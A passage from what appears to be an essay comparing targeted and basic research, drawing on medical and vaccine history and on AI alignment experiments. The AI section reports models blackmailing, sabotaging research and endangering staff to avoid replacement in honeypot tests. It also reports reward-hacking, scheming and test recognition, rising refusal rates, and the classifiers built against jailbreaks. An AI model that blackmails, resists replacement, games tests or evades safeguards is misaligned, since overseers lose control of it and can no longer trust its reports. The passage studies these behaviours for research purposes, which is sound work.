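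Differences in definitions also widened the gap between the results. Hindsight counted only events that included some testing of an idea, which IEEE Technology and Society Magazine suggests could exclude discoveries that nobody tried to apply at the time. In TRACES, a separate team independently classified the events for each innovation, and a team that read "for a specific application" strictly could put a lot of fairly practical work in the non-mission category. Simple counts also give every event the same weight, however important it was.

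Each agency found that the kind of research it paid for had been the most useful. The agencies need not have been dishonest, since each had reasonable grounds for its choices. Anyone who tries to settle the alignment question by tracing today's safeguards will face the same choices. Comparing one model's safety training with its predecessor's would turn up mostly targeted engineering, while tracing the first AI assistants to their origins would turn up decades of research on neural networks and learning.

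### Heart and lung medicine

Two American doctors, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, worried that politicians were applying Hindsight's lessons to medicine. President Lyndon Johnson had said in 1966 that plenty of basic research had been done and that it was time to "zero in on the targets". Comroe and Dripps published their reply in *Science* in 1976. Grant, Green and Mason later reconstructed their method in *From Bedside to Bench* (2003).

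Comroe and Dripps asked physicians to name the most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs. Specialists voted for a top ten that included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. With the help of 144 consultants, Comroe and Dripps listed 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required, and they selected 529 key articles from about 4,000. In 41% of the key articles, the scientists had shown no interest in any medical problem. In a second classification, 62% of the entries counted as basic research.

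The two percentages differ because Comroe and Dripps called research basic if it tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, even when the scientist had a disease in mind. Basic research with a medical aim accounts for 25 points of the 62%, so counting only basic research without one would give 37%. The share of articles with no medical aim also varied a lot between advances. It was 56% for new methods of diagnosis but only 16% for polio, where people had been trying to defeat one known disease.

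The choice of advances was also open to dispute. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* (Greek and Greek, 2010), which argues against such use, repeats Richard Smith's objection in the *British Medical Journal* in 1987 that the top ten left out the discovery that smoking damages the heart and lungs, which came from studying patients and was arguably more useful to doctors than anything on the list.

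### An attempt to repeat the result

Grant, Green and Mason tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study in another field, the intensive care of newborn babies, and concluded that it couldn't be repeated. They didn't know how Comroe and Dripps had chosen their experts or settled disagreements. They also found no natural point at which to stop tracing an advance back to earlier work. For instance, giving steroids to women at risk of premature labour helps the baby's lungs to mature, but doctors adopted the treatment widely only after a meta-analysis combined the results of many trials. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential to the advance, and by the same reasoning so was much of the mathematics behind that method.

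They switched to a more mechanical method. They chose five advances in newborn care, collected recent papers on each, and took the 5% of works that those papers cited most often. They repeated this until they had four generations of papers, then used a standard classification of journals to decide which were basic. In the oldest generation, typically about 17 years before the newest, they reported that between 2% and 21% of the papers were basic. (Their own table gives 23% for steroids.)

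This is much lower than 62%, but the method made a low figure likely. More than a third of the papers had appeared in journals with no classification, and Grant and colleagues still counted these in the total when calculating percentages. Without them, the basic share of the oldest papers rises to 39% for artificial surfactant, a substance that keeps premature babies' lungs open, and to 37% for steroids. It stays below 10% for ultrasound and intravenous feeding. For surfactant and steroids, the basic share also grew with each step back in time, so a longer search might have found a higher share. Grant and colleagues acknowledged serious limitations in their method, and their stronger conclusion is that the 62% figure was unreliable.

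The steroid treatment began with an unplanned observation in the 1960s, when Graham Liggins was using steroids to trigger labour in sheep and noticed that lambs born too early could breathe. By 1972 it had been tested in a trial in women, but routine use took more than two decades longer. Curiosity may deserve credit for the discovery, but more of it would not have helped during most of that delay, because doctors lacked clear enough evidence to change what they did. Applied researchers supplied that evidence.

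### Following research forwards

Like Yaqub's collected stories, all of these studies began with successes and left out the research that had failed, whether basic or applied. Comroe and Dripps's 62% therefore doesn't measure the chance that a basic project will lead to an advance. A field could supply most of the key articles because it published more than other fields did.

One remedy is to pick research first and then see what came of it, as Li and colleagues did with NIH grants. Greek and Greek describe an earlier study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, which followed 101 basic research papers that appeared in leading journals between 1979 and 1983 and made promising claims about medical uses. By 2003, 27 had led to randomised trials and five to licensed treatments. The study had no matching group of applied papers, so it cannot show that the money would have done more good elsewhere.

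According to SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, Project Retrosight compared basic and clinical research by studying 29 grants for work on heart disease and stroke in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Its researchers found that over 15 to 20 years, clinical research had more effect on society and basic research had more effect on other academics. The sample is small and the period favours clinical work, but that period is the relevant one for anyone who expects dangerous AI within two decades.

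### The spike protein in COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are closer to a test of preparing for an unforeseen problem, because researchers had finished some of the most useful work before the virus was known. That work began with respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes dangerous lung infections in infants and old people. In a trial in the 1960s, children who had received a vaccine made from killed virus became sicker than other children when they caught RSV, and two of them died. Part of the explanation was a protein on the virus's surface that changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell. The most powerful antibodies recognise the protein's original shape, which is unstable. In 2013 Jason McLellan, Barney Graham, Peter Kwong and colleagues at NIH published the structure of that shape and a way to lock the protein into it.

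McLellan and Graham then turned to MERS, a deadly disease that doctors first identified in 2012. Its coronavirus has a spike protein that changes shape in a similar way. With Andrew Ward and others, they first worked out the structure of the spike from HKU1, a coronavirus that causes colds. In 2017 the group reported that replacing two amino acids in the MERS spike with proline, a particularly stiff amino acid, held the spike in the shape they wanted. The same change worked in related coronaviruses.

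Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Within days, NIH and Moderna settled on a vaccine design that included the two prolines, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. Pfizer and BioNTech, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax used the same change in their vaccines.

| Earlier work | What the researchers wanted at the time | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
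| Adding prolines to influenza's fusion protein (1998) | To test a theory of how the protein springs open | Closest to curiosity |
| Locking the RSV protein into its first shape (2013) | An RSV vaccine | Aimed at another named virus |
| Stabilising the MERS spike (2017) | A MERS vaccine, and a method for related viruses | Aimed at another named virus, with a wider use in view |
| Chemically modified messenger RNA (2005) | RNA that cells would accept, for use in many treatments | General platform |
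| Fatty particles that carry RNA into cells | Delivery of RNA drugs, including one for a rare inherited disease | General platform |

Most of the work in the table was meant to have a practical use. The RSV researchers were trying to understand one protein to make one vaccine, and understanding how it worked let them move to another virus. The first RSV vaccines to use the discovery won approval in 2023, after it had already brought the unplanned benefit for the other virus. As in the NIH windfall study, research on one disease helped with another.

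How much credit each kind of research gets still depends on how someone traces the history. Someone following Hindsight's rules could compare the 2020 vaccines with the experimental ones made after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and would find mainly targeted and platform work. Someone following TRACES would go back further, to the influenza experiments of 1998 and then to the physics behind the microscopes that revealed the spike's structure. Both histories would leave out most of the work on an HIV vaccine. Structural biologists, including Kwong, have worked on HIV for decades without producing a licensed vaccine. A history that started with HIV would make the same kind of research look like a poor investment, although some of the methods and people from HIV research later helped with RSV.

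It is also unclear how much the two prolines helped. AstraZeneca's vaccine used an ordinary spike and still prevented about three quarters of symptomatic cases in its main American trial. CureVac's vaccine used the stabilised spike but not the chemically modified RNA, and was only about 48% effective. The comparison is rough, because CureVac's vaccine also used a low dose and was tested against newer variants, but it suggests that the general platform may have contributed at least as much as the spike design, and that useful vaccines would have existed without the MERS work.

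Calling the virus "unforeseen" also overstates the surprise. SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could jump from animals to people and kill them, and the World Health Organization (WHO) had put both on its list of priorities for research, but nobody had described this particular coronavirus. The nearest parallel in alignment is a new kind of sabotage that shares a cause with one already on developers' lists. In the worked model, that overlap favours targeted work. The vaccine case therefore strongly supports studying the mechanism behind a known failure, but gives much weaker support to research that isn't aimed at any failure.

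### Preparing for families of viruses

Graham had been arguing for a more deliberate version of this approach, known as the prototype-pathogen strategy. Viruses from roughly 25 families infect people. Before an epidemic began, scientists would choose one or two representatives of each family, work out the structures of their surface proteins, and test vaccine designs on them. If a related virus then emerged, they could adapt that work. Graham's team and Moderna had been planning a practice run with Nipah virus when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and they applied the plan to COVID-19 instead.

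The strategy falls between defending against one listed danger and pursuing open-ended science. It costs more than preparing for a few priority pathogens. In 2021 Anthony Fauci, then head of the NIH institute for infectious diseases, estimated that a programme covering about 20 virus families would need a few billion dollars a year. In 2024 the WHO published a similar framework, after more than 200 scientists had assessed 1,652 pathogens.

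The first licensed Ebola vaccine protects against the Zaire species of the virus but not the Sudan species. When the Sudan species broke out in Uganda in September 2022, doses of an experimental vaccine did not arrive until December, when the outbreak was nearly over. In 2025, doctors began a vaccine trial four days after the government announced another outbreak. The method of making the Zaire vaccine could be reused to make one for the Sudan species, but it saved time only once somebody had made doses and planned a trial.

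A developer of AI systems could copy the strategy by studying one example of each family of failures closely and building defences that can be adapted to the rest, but it would first need to know what the families are. Virologists can compare genomes and proteins, which gives them good reason to expect related viruses to infect cells in similar ways. Alignment researchers have nothing as reliable. Two failures that look alike, such as two lies, may have different causes, while blackmail and sabotage may share one. Research into general understanding could make targeted defences more useful by working out which failures belong together. This is a narrower case for such research than Ngo's hope for a deep theory of intelligence, but it is much easier to test.

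### Targeted research in wartime

The Second World War is the best large example of targeted research with wide later benefits. Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to do urgent military research, including work on radar, fuses that explode near their targets, and the mass production of penicillin. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that places where the office had supported more research in a technology kept producing more patents in it until at least the 1970s. New firms and jobs in high-technology industries followed. The programme also shifted American invention as a whole towards the technologies it had funded.

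Some of the benefits were scientific. Radar researchers learned to make much purer silicon and germanium, which helped lead to the transistor, and physicists used their new skill with microwaves to study atoms and stars.

Bush, who championed basic research in his 1945 report, could reply that his office had been drawing down a stock of earlier discoveries. Alexander Fleming had noticed the effect of penicillin mould in 1928, long before anyone paid to produce the drug in bulk, and radar depended on nineteenth-century physics. Gross and Sampat's evidence cannot test this argument because, like the NIH windfall study, it compares more funding with less rather than targeted research with undirected research.

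The findings weaken the assumption that targeted work has no lasting benefit once its target is gone. The wartime programme created teams, equipment and centres of expertise that people could turn to other problems, and a large effort to defend against known AI failures might do the same.

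## Training experiments: does a fix for one failure carry over to others?

Targeted work on AI could spill over more directly than the wartime research programme did, because training a model not to do one harmful thing might also make it less likely to do others. This would strengthen the case for targeted defences. Researchers can check for it without waiting decades, by training a model on one kind of situation and testing it on another.

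### Why the models blackmailed

Anthropic's work on blackmail by its own models is the most detailed experiment of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues began with three possible explanations for the behaviour of the Claude 4 models. The training meant to make the models helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded blackmail. The behaviour might have been a side effect of training for other abilities, such as coding. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that a model in an unfamiliar situation would fall back on patterns from the text it had first learned to predict, which included a lot of science fiction about AI systems that turn on people.

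They came to favour the gap explanation partly because of a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. Safety training had shaped how the model behaved as Claude, and a different name seems to have weakened that influence.

Next they tried to change the patterns. They took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of fiction about AI systems that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. After some ordinary chat training, this model still misbehaved significantly less often than one that hadn't been trained on the stories.

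They also trained several versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The models' behaviour improved, even in the version that had received no special preparation. This suggests that reinforcement learning had not been teaching models to blackmail, since more of it should then have made them worse.

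This is good evidence against an accidental reward in the safety training. It is weaker evidence against a side effect of training for other abilities, because all the tasks in this experiment were meant to make models less harmful. The stories are also inconclusive, since they might have helped whatever the cause was. A gap is still the best supported explanation, and another experiment adds a little support. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary safety tasks, in which a user makes a harmful request in a chat, and added descriptions of software tools that the model had no reason to use. Models trained on a mixture that included these altered tasks improved faster on the honeypots.

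### Near-copies of the test against advice for users

To find a remedy, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across their three honeypots.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with ordinary good responses | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
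| Near-copies, with responses that explain the ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The assistant did the right thing in every one of the near-copies, so the small improvement from the ordinary responses surprised the researchers. To get better responses, they temporarily added instructions to the prompt, such as to act openly and to respect established rules, and removed them before training. The new responses ended in the same decisions, but in them the assistant was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations than to pass over the opportunity without comment.

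In one of the advice examples, the user runs cybersecurity for a power grid and asks whether automated defences should be able to act more often without human approval. The assistant declines to choose a threshold. It suggests finding out why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and whether the approval process could be made faster.

The researchers also tested how much each step in producing this data contributed to its success. In the last step, Claude rewrote every answer with the relevant part of its constitution in view. (The constitution is Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave.) Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, worse than the result from near-copies with ordinary responses. Advice on varied subjects was therefore of little use until the answers were very good, and good answers had improved the near-copies just as dramatically.

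Breadth mattered more on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour on tests the researchers had kept separate. Kutasov and colleagues consider this a risk in itself, because developers lose a warning sign while most of the problem remains.

Anthropic had already released two models trained partly on near-copies of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4. The result does fit the earlier finding that Sonnet 4.5 had become very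 good at recognising tests, since training on near-copies of a test is an obvious way for a model to learn what it looks like.

These experiments compare ways of training models, and only indirectly ways of doing research. The advice data was itself a targeted mitigation. To produce it, the researchers first described the failure that worried them, a model "willing to take extreme action to advance its interests", and asked for principles relevant to that problem.

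The success came partly from searching for the cause of the failure. The fictional stories were based on the idea that the model was falling back on patterns in the text it was originally trained on. The advice data came more from trial and error, and the theory that it works by teaching ethical reasoning came afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many variants of their data was one of the most important parts of the project. The comparison did not use research on how networks work internally.

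### Teaching principles through documents

Encouraged by the advice data, Kutasov and colleagues tried teaching the constitution directly. They had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and stories that discussed the constitution or showed an AI acting on it, and trained a model on them before it learned to chat. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. (The starting rate is higher than in the table because it covers only blackmail, in a model that had not been through Anthropic's full safety training.)

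Training a model on documents can influence what it learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) first trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining why the assistant prefers certain cheeses. One copy's documents said it likes affordable things, and the other's said it likes American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy went on to favour cheaper art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

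They then tested the method on two of Alibaba's Qwen models in a scenario where an email assistant discovers it may be replaced and can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent it. Training on documents and then on example conversations reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training only on example conversations that included the assistant's reasoning reduced them to 48% and 14%. But with enough of those conversations, the newer model reached almost zero without the documents, so the method's main advantage may be that it needs fewer examples.

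This test was also close to the models' training, because both dealt specifically with self-preservation. The principles in the documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. As with the advice data, the researchers had started from a particular failure and looked for a general way to prevent it.

Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared two ways of improving a short list of rules: explaining the values behind them and adding more detailed rules. Both reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations were better at stopping models from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. In the older model, the rate of such twisting fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. That supports Anthropic's emphasis on reasons, although detailed rules did better than one might expect from the argument about unblocked strategies.

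In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one commenter argued that a model should learn such principles before it has any concept of itself. Otherwise it might conclude that its developers want it to display certain traits and that it should play along for now. One of the researchers agreed that the order could matter. The method normally comes before chat training, but they ran the email tests on models that could already chat, to see whether it would help with finished products.

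### Whether the benefit survives later training

Companies keep training their models after any safety training, so a fix has to survive what comes later. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefit of the documents survived reinforcement learning, and the two together worked better than either alone. But the reinforcement learning consisted of tasks meant to reduce harm, so it had the same aim as the documents.

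OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found a much weaker result when the later training had nothing to do with safety. It compared three models: one trained on 340 million tokens about AI systems that behave well, one trained on the same amount about AI systems that behave badly, and one that skipped this stage. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and general reasoning. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models still differed in the expected order. In tests where a model acts with software tools, their average scores were not significantly different.

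Blackmail was a partial exception, because the model trained on good examples did better on it than the others, which agrees with Anthropic's finding. But on a benchmark of concern for human welfare, the model trained on bad examples did best. OpenAI could not explain this, but suggested that any documents about misalignment might make the subject more prominent to a model and help it learn good behaviour later. OpenAI also pointed out that document training may make models better at recognising tests without making them behave better elsewhere. This objection applies to the Qwen results too, and Li and Wichers report no check for it.

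The result was worse still when later training rewarded cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one bad habit starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. Inoculation prompting can prevent this by telling the model during training that the habit is acceptable in that setting. Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could give the same protection in advance. They trained a Meta model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating on programming tasks as a useful way for developers to find flaws, then gave it tasks with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating.

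The model seemed to have absorbed the message, since it spoke well of cheating, defended this view in debates and approved of its own dishonest solutions. But after it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. Jose and Stastny found that documents could create a new association, for example between cheating and a particular ethical opinion, but did not reliably override the existing association between cheating and being bad. Kutasov and colleagues had not claimed that their methods would protect a model in training that encourages cheating.

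These three experiments used different models and documents, so the kind of later training may not be the only reason their results differ. They still show that asking a model about its principles is a poor way to test whether a fix has worked.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar experience when it tried Anthropic's methods on Gemini 3 Flash. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that the team's models could recite the intended traits long before they reliably acted on them. Training on example conversations improved results on all four safety tests, one of which has a simulated patient try to get a therapist to confirm his delusions. Training on documents helped on most of the tests, but only after many weeks of failed attempts, some of which severely damaged the model's other abilities. The basic result with conversations therefore holds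 for a second company's models, but the result with documents seems to depend on details that are hard to get right.

The team also found side effects that a safety test could miss. After training on examples of asking for clarification when a question was vague, the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Other data made the model worse at using software tools, which can look like good behaviour in some tests because a model that cannot use a tool cannot misuse it either.

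### Rewarding good behaviour in one subject

The widest carry-over so far comes from an OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose fifteen desirable traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model write realistic conversations that called for these traits in twelve subject areas, including medicine, law and engineering. They replaced 5% of the data in otherwise normal reinforcement learning with these conversations, and compared the resulting model with one that had received the same amount of normal training.

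The new model did better on 44 of 53 separately designed tests, by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all of them. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model became significantly worse on three. In a stricter experiment, every added conversation was about health, and the resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. On impossible programming tasks, where a model can succeed only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1.

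Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained on conversations from the full set of subjects but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. None of the ten representative tests improved significantly, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven. The benefit therefore depended on rewarding the traits, since practising on difficult conversations was not enough to produce it.

Part of the improvement came from the new model refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13% to 24% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. On only the questions that both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

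Evaluation awareness is harder to rule out. Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real ChatGPT conversations, which a model should find harder to recognise as a test. The new model did better on 14 of them, but the average improvement was only 3.6 points. The average across all 53 tests was 9.1 points, so the other 37 must have improved by about 11.5. The two groups may simply have measured different things, or some of the improvement may disappear when a situation looks real. In the second case, 3.6 points is the better guide to what users would notice.

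Earlier training had aimed more directly at scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve. OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research studied this in 2025 with tests for "covert actions" such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. Researchers have since used these tests to check whether broader training carries over. OpenAI's documents about well-behaved AI made no consistent difference on them. Training on beneficial traits improved scores for both scheming and deceptive tool use, although it did not explicitly teach good tool use. Refusals rose by 10 and 16 points on those tests, but deceptive tool use also fell when neither model refused. Evaluation awareness may have inflated these scores too.

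Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether OpenAI models that did well on one alignment test tended to do well on others. The average correlation was weak, at about 0.11 where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but higher than chance would produce. A single shared factor accounted for 28% of the variation between tests, against 15% to 21% expected by chance. The researchers consider this a sign that different failures have common causes, and the success of health training supports that view. On these figures, though, most of what makes a model do well or badly on one test has little to do with the others, so a developer can't assume that fixing one failure will fix the rest.

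There is some evidence that the benefit lasts. When the researchers trained models to give dangerous medical advice, scores on general alignment questions fell by 0.46 in a model that had not been through reinforcement learning, but by only 0.07 in the one trained on beneficial traits. The comparison did not include a model that had received only ordinary reinforcement learning, which might have given much of the same protection.

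### Blocking help with weapons

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which were not designed to carry over to other failures, are the best case for targeted mitigation. They are separate systems that monitor conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" here is a list of rules about what Claude may discuss. It allows ordinary chemistry homework, for example, but not instructions for making a chemical weapon. A language model uses the rules to write many examples, and the classifiers learn from those.

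Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. When Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for defeating the system, they found one method that worked across many different questions. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by almost 24%, and Claude refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that the extra computing and refusals made the system less practical to deploy.

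The second version adds far less computation, about 1% according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked across many questions. These figures date from January 2026, and the system may need further work to stay as effective as attackers adapt.

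Few broad methods can match this record against a single danger. The classifiers work regardless of why Claude would answer a dangerous question or whether it has good principles. But developers must be able to describe the danger in words and recognise it in a conversation, and the classifiers offer no protection against blackmail or sabotage. The method is easier to reuse than the classifiers themselves, since a company could write rules about another subject and train new classifiers on them. Even Kutasov and colleagues, who argue for broad training, think it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as one known way of getting round a model's safeguards.

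General understanding also helped reduce the compute this targeted defence needs. The second version starts with a probe that reads Claude's internal activity, which the model computes anyway, and passes only suspicious conversations to a classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic says the technique builds on its interpretability research.

### From single models to teams

Developers mostly train and test models one at a time, but companies increasingly use them in teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour carries over to teams. They asked each of five Claude models to build software, first alone and then as a team of nine copies, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers.

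One task was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The models were instructed to aim to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No system could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The models had to choose between safety and savings, and the researchers used a single model's choice as the standard for its team.

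Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught a 59-percentage-point smaller share of cases in teams than alone. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has used its principle-based training on every model it has released since Opus 4.5, so two of the models with large gaps had received it, as had Sonnet 4.6, which hardly changed in a team. Opus 4.1, an older model, had not. Teaching a model why to behave well evidently doesn't guarantee that a team of its copies will behave well.

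More capable models did not consistently have larger or smaller gaps. In a second task, the models built a system to recommend news articles, and many of the most popular articles were false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted the result of either task from tests of single models or from the result of the other task.

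Having the programmers review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's work, worked better, though it helped some models much more than others. The most reliable solution combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this combination brought every model's team back to roughly the standard of the model working alone. On the news task, it came close for every model except Opus 4.6, whose team remained 8 points behind.

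The success of the safety lead suggested an explanation, diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in human bystanders. In the records of the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams were less likely than single models to test the finished system, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they did discover it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single models, but only 6% of the benefit of the safety document, which seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The explanation therefore fits mainly the sepsis task, even though the remedy works fairly well on both.

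## Experiments comparing interpretability tools with simpler methods

Srinivasan and colleagues found a remedy for unsafe teams by changing instructions and reading the teams' records, without examining any model's internal activity. Interpretability researchers hope that examining that activity will eventually allow much more. Their work is the largest test so far of whether research aimed at understanding produces usable tools. Since early 2025, several groups have compared one of the field's best-known products, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), with simpler methods on the same tasks.

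### Training a sparse autoencoder

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are hard to interpret because a typical one responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model has more concepts to represent than numbers in the list, so it stores each concept as a direction, meaning a pattern across the list, and many of these directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network trained to recover these directions.

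Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers record the model's activity at one layer while it processes a large amount of text. The SAE's encoder turns each recorded list, x, into a much longer list of features, z, and sets every feature below a threshold to zero. The decoder has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds the results together, which gives x̂, an approximation of the original list. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following quantity as small as possible:

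‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the features that are not zero, and λ sets the penalty for each. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy the activity instead of separating it into features. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model, only about ten of 131,000 features are active at a time. Training does not name the features, so a language model usually labels each one afterwards from the passages that activate it, for example "mentions of living rooms".

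Researchers judged new SAEs largely by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of active features. But nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so a lower error could mean that the features match those concepts better, or only that the SAE is better at compression. A second common score, the average interpretability of the features, can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine an SAE in which a small group of features reproduces nearly all the activity, while each of the others responds to one particular pair of words. Its average feature would be easy to interpret, although the small group that reproduces the activity would explain nothing.

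*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024 by using each to classify text. The newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same group, suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

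### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues reported a test of SAEs on recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, a task where they had expected SAEs to do well. An ordinary linear probe can use any pattern in a model's activity that separates harmful from harmless examples, including accidental patterns that disappear in new data. The researchers predicted that a probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features would rely on accidental patterns less often.

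The researchers collected harmful and harmless requests to a Gemma 2 chat model and disguised many of them. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text designed to get round a model's safeguards. Some harmless ones contained harmful-looking text but asked the model only to count the words in it. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, using four jailbreaks. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless disguises, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

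The linear probe scored 0.999 on this test, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best single SAE feature could not properly separate the training examples. A combination of about twenty features separated them and did well on similar new prompts, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

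Reconstruction error explains part of the result. A linear probe scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, and about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones, when it worked from an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity. "Harmful intent" may also not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and Smith and colleagues came to doubt whether even a perfect SAE should have beaten the simpler method. Their experiment is stronger evidence that current SAEs are not very useful for this task than evidence of why. It contributed to the team's change of strategy, as did similar results elsewhere, such as Apollo Research's finding that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

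### A wider range of classification tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 tasks, since any single task might have been a bad match for SAEs. In some, a probe had to decide whether a headline had appeared on a front page, or whether one sentence followed logically from another. The researchers measured whether adding SAE probes would help a practitioner who already has five standard kinds of classifier. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on one set of examples and then uses it on another set. This prevents SAEs from looking good merely because someone tried many of them and reported the one that happened to score best.

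With plenty of training data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabelling up to half of the examples. SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. They also did worse than a standard classifier when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. One feature, for example, recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French.

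Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how such an advantage could arise. When all methods could use only the last token of a prompt, SAE probes outperformed the others on 2.2% of tasks. The figure rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use the whole prompt, then fell to 8.7% when the other methods could too. The group had wanted SAEs to succeed, but several encouraging results disappeared when they looked harder for a good alternative.

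More recent work supports the warning about weak comparisons, but only as a partial explanation of the disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey from October 2026, notes that some studies favouring SAEs also tried using the whole prompt. These studies differ from the negative ones in other ways, including their data and how they chose features, so nobody can yet attribute the whole disagreement to one cause.

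### Changing what a model writes

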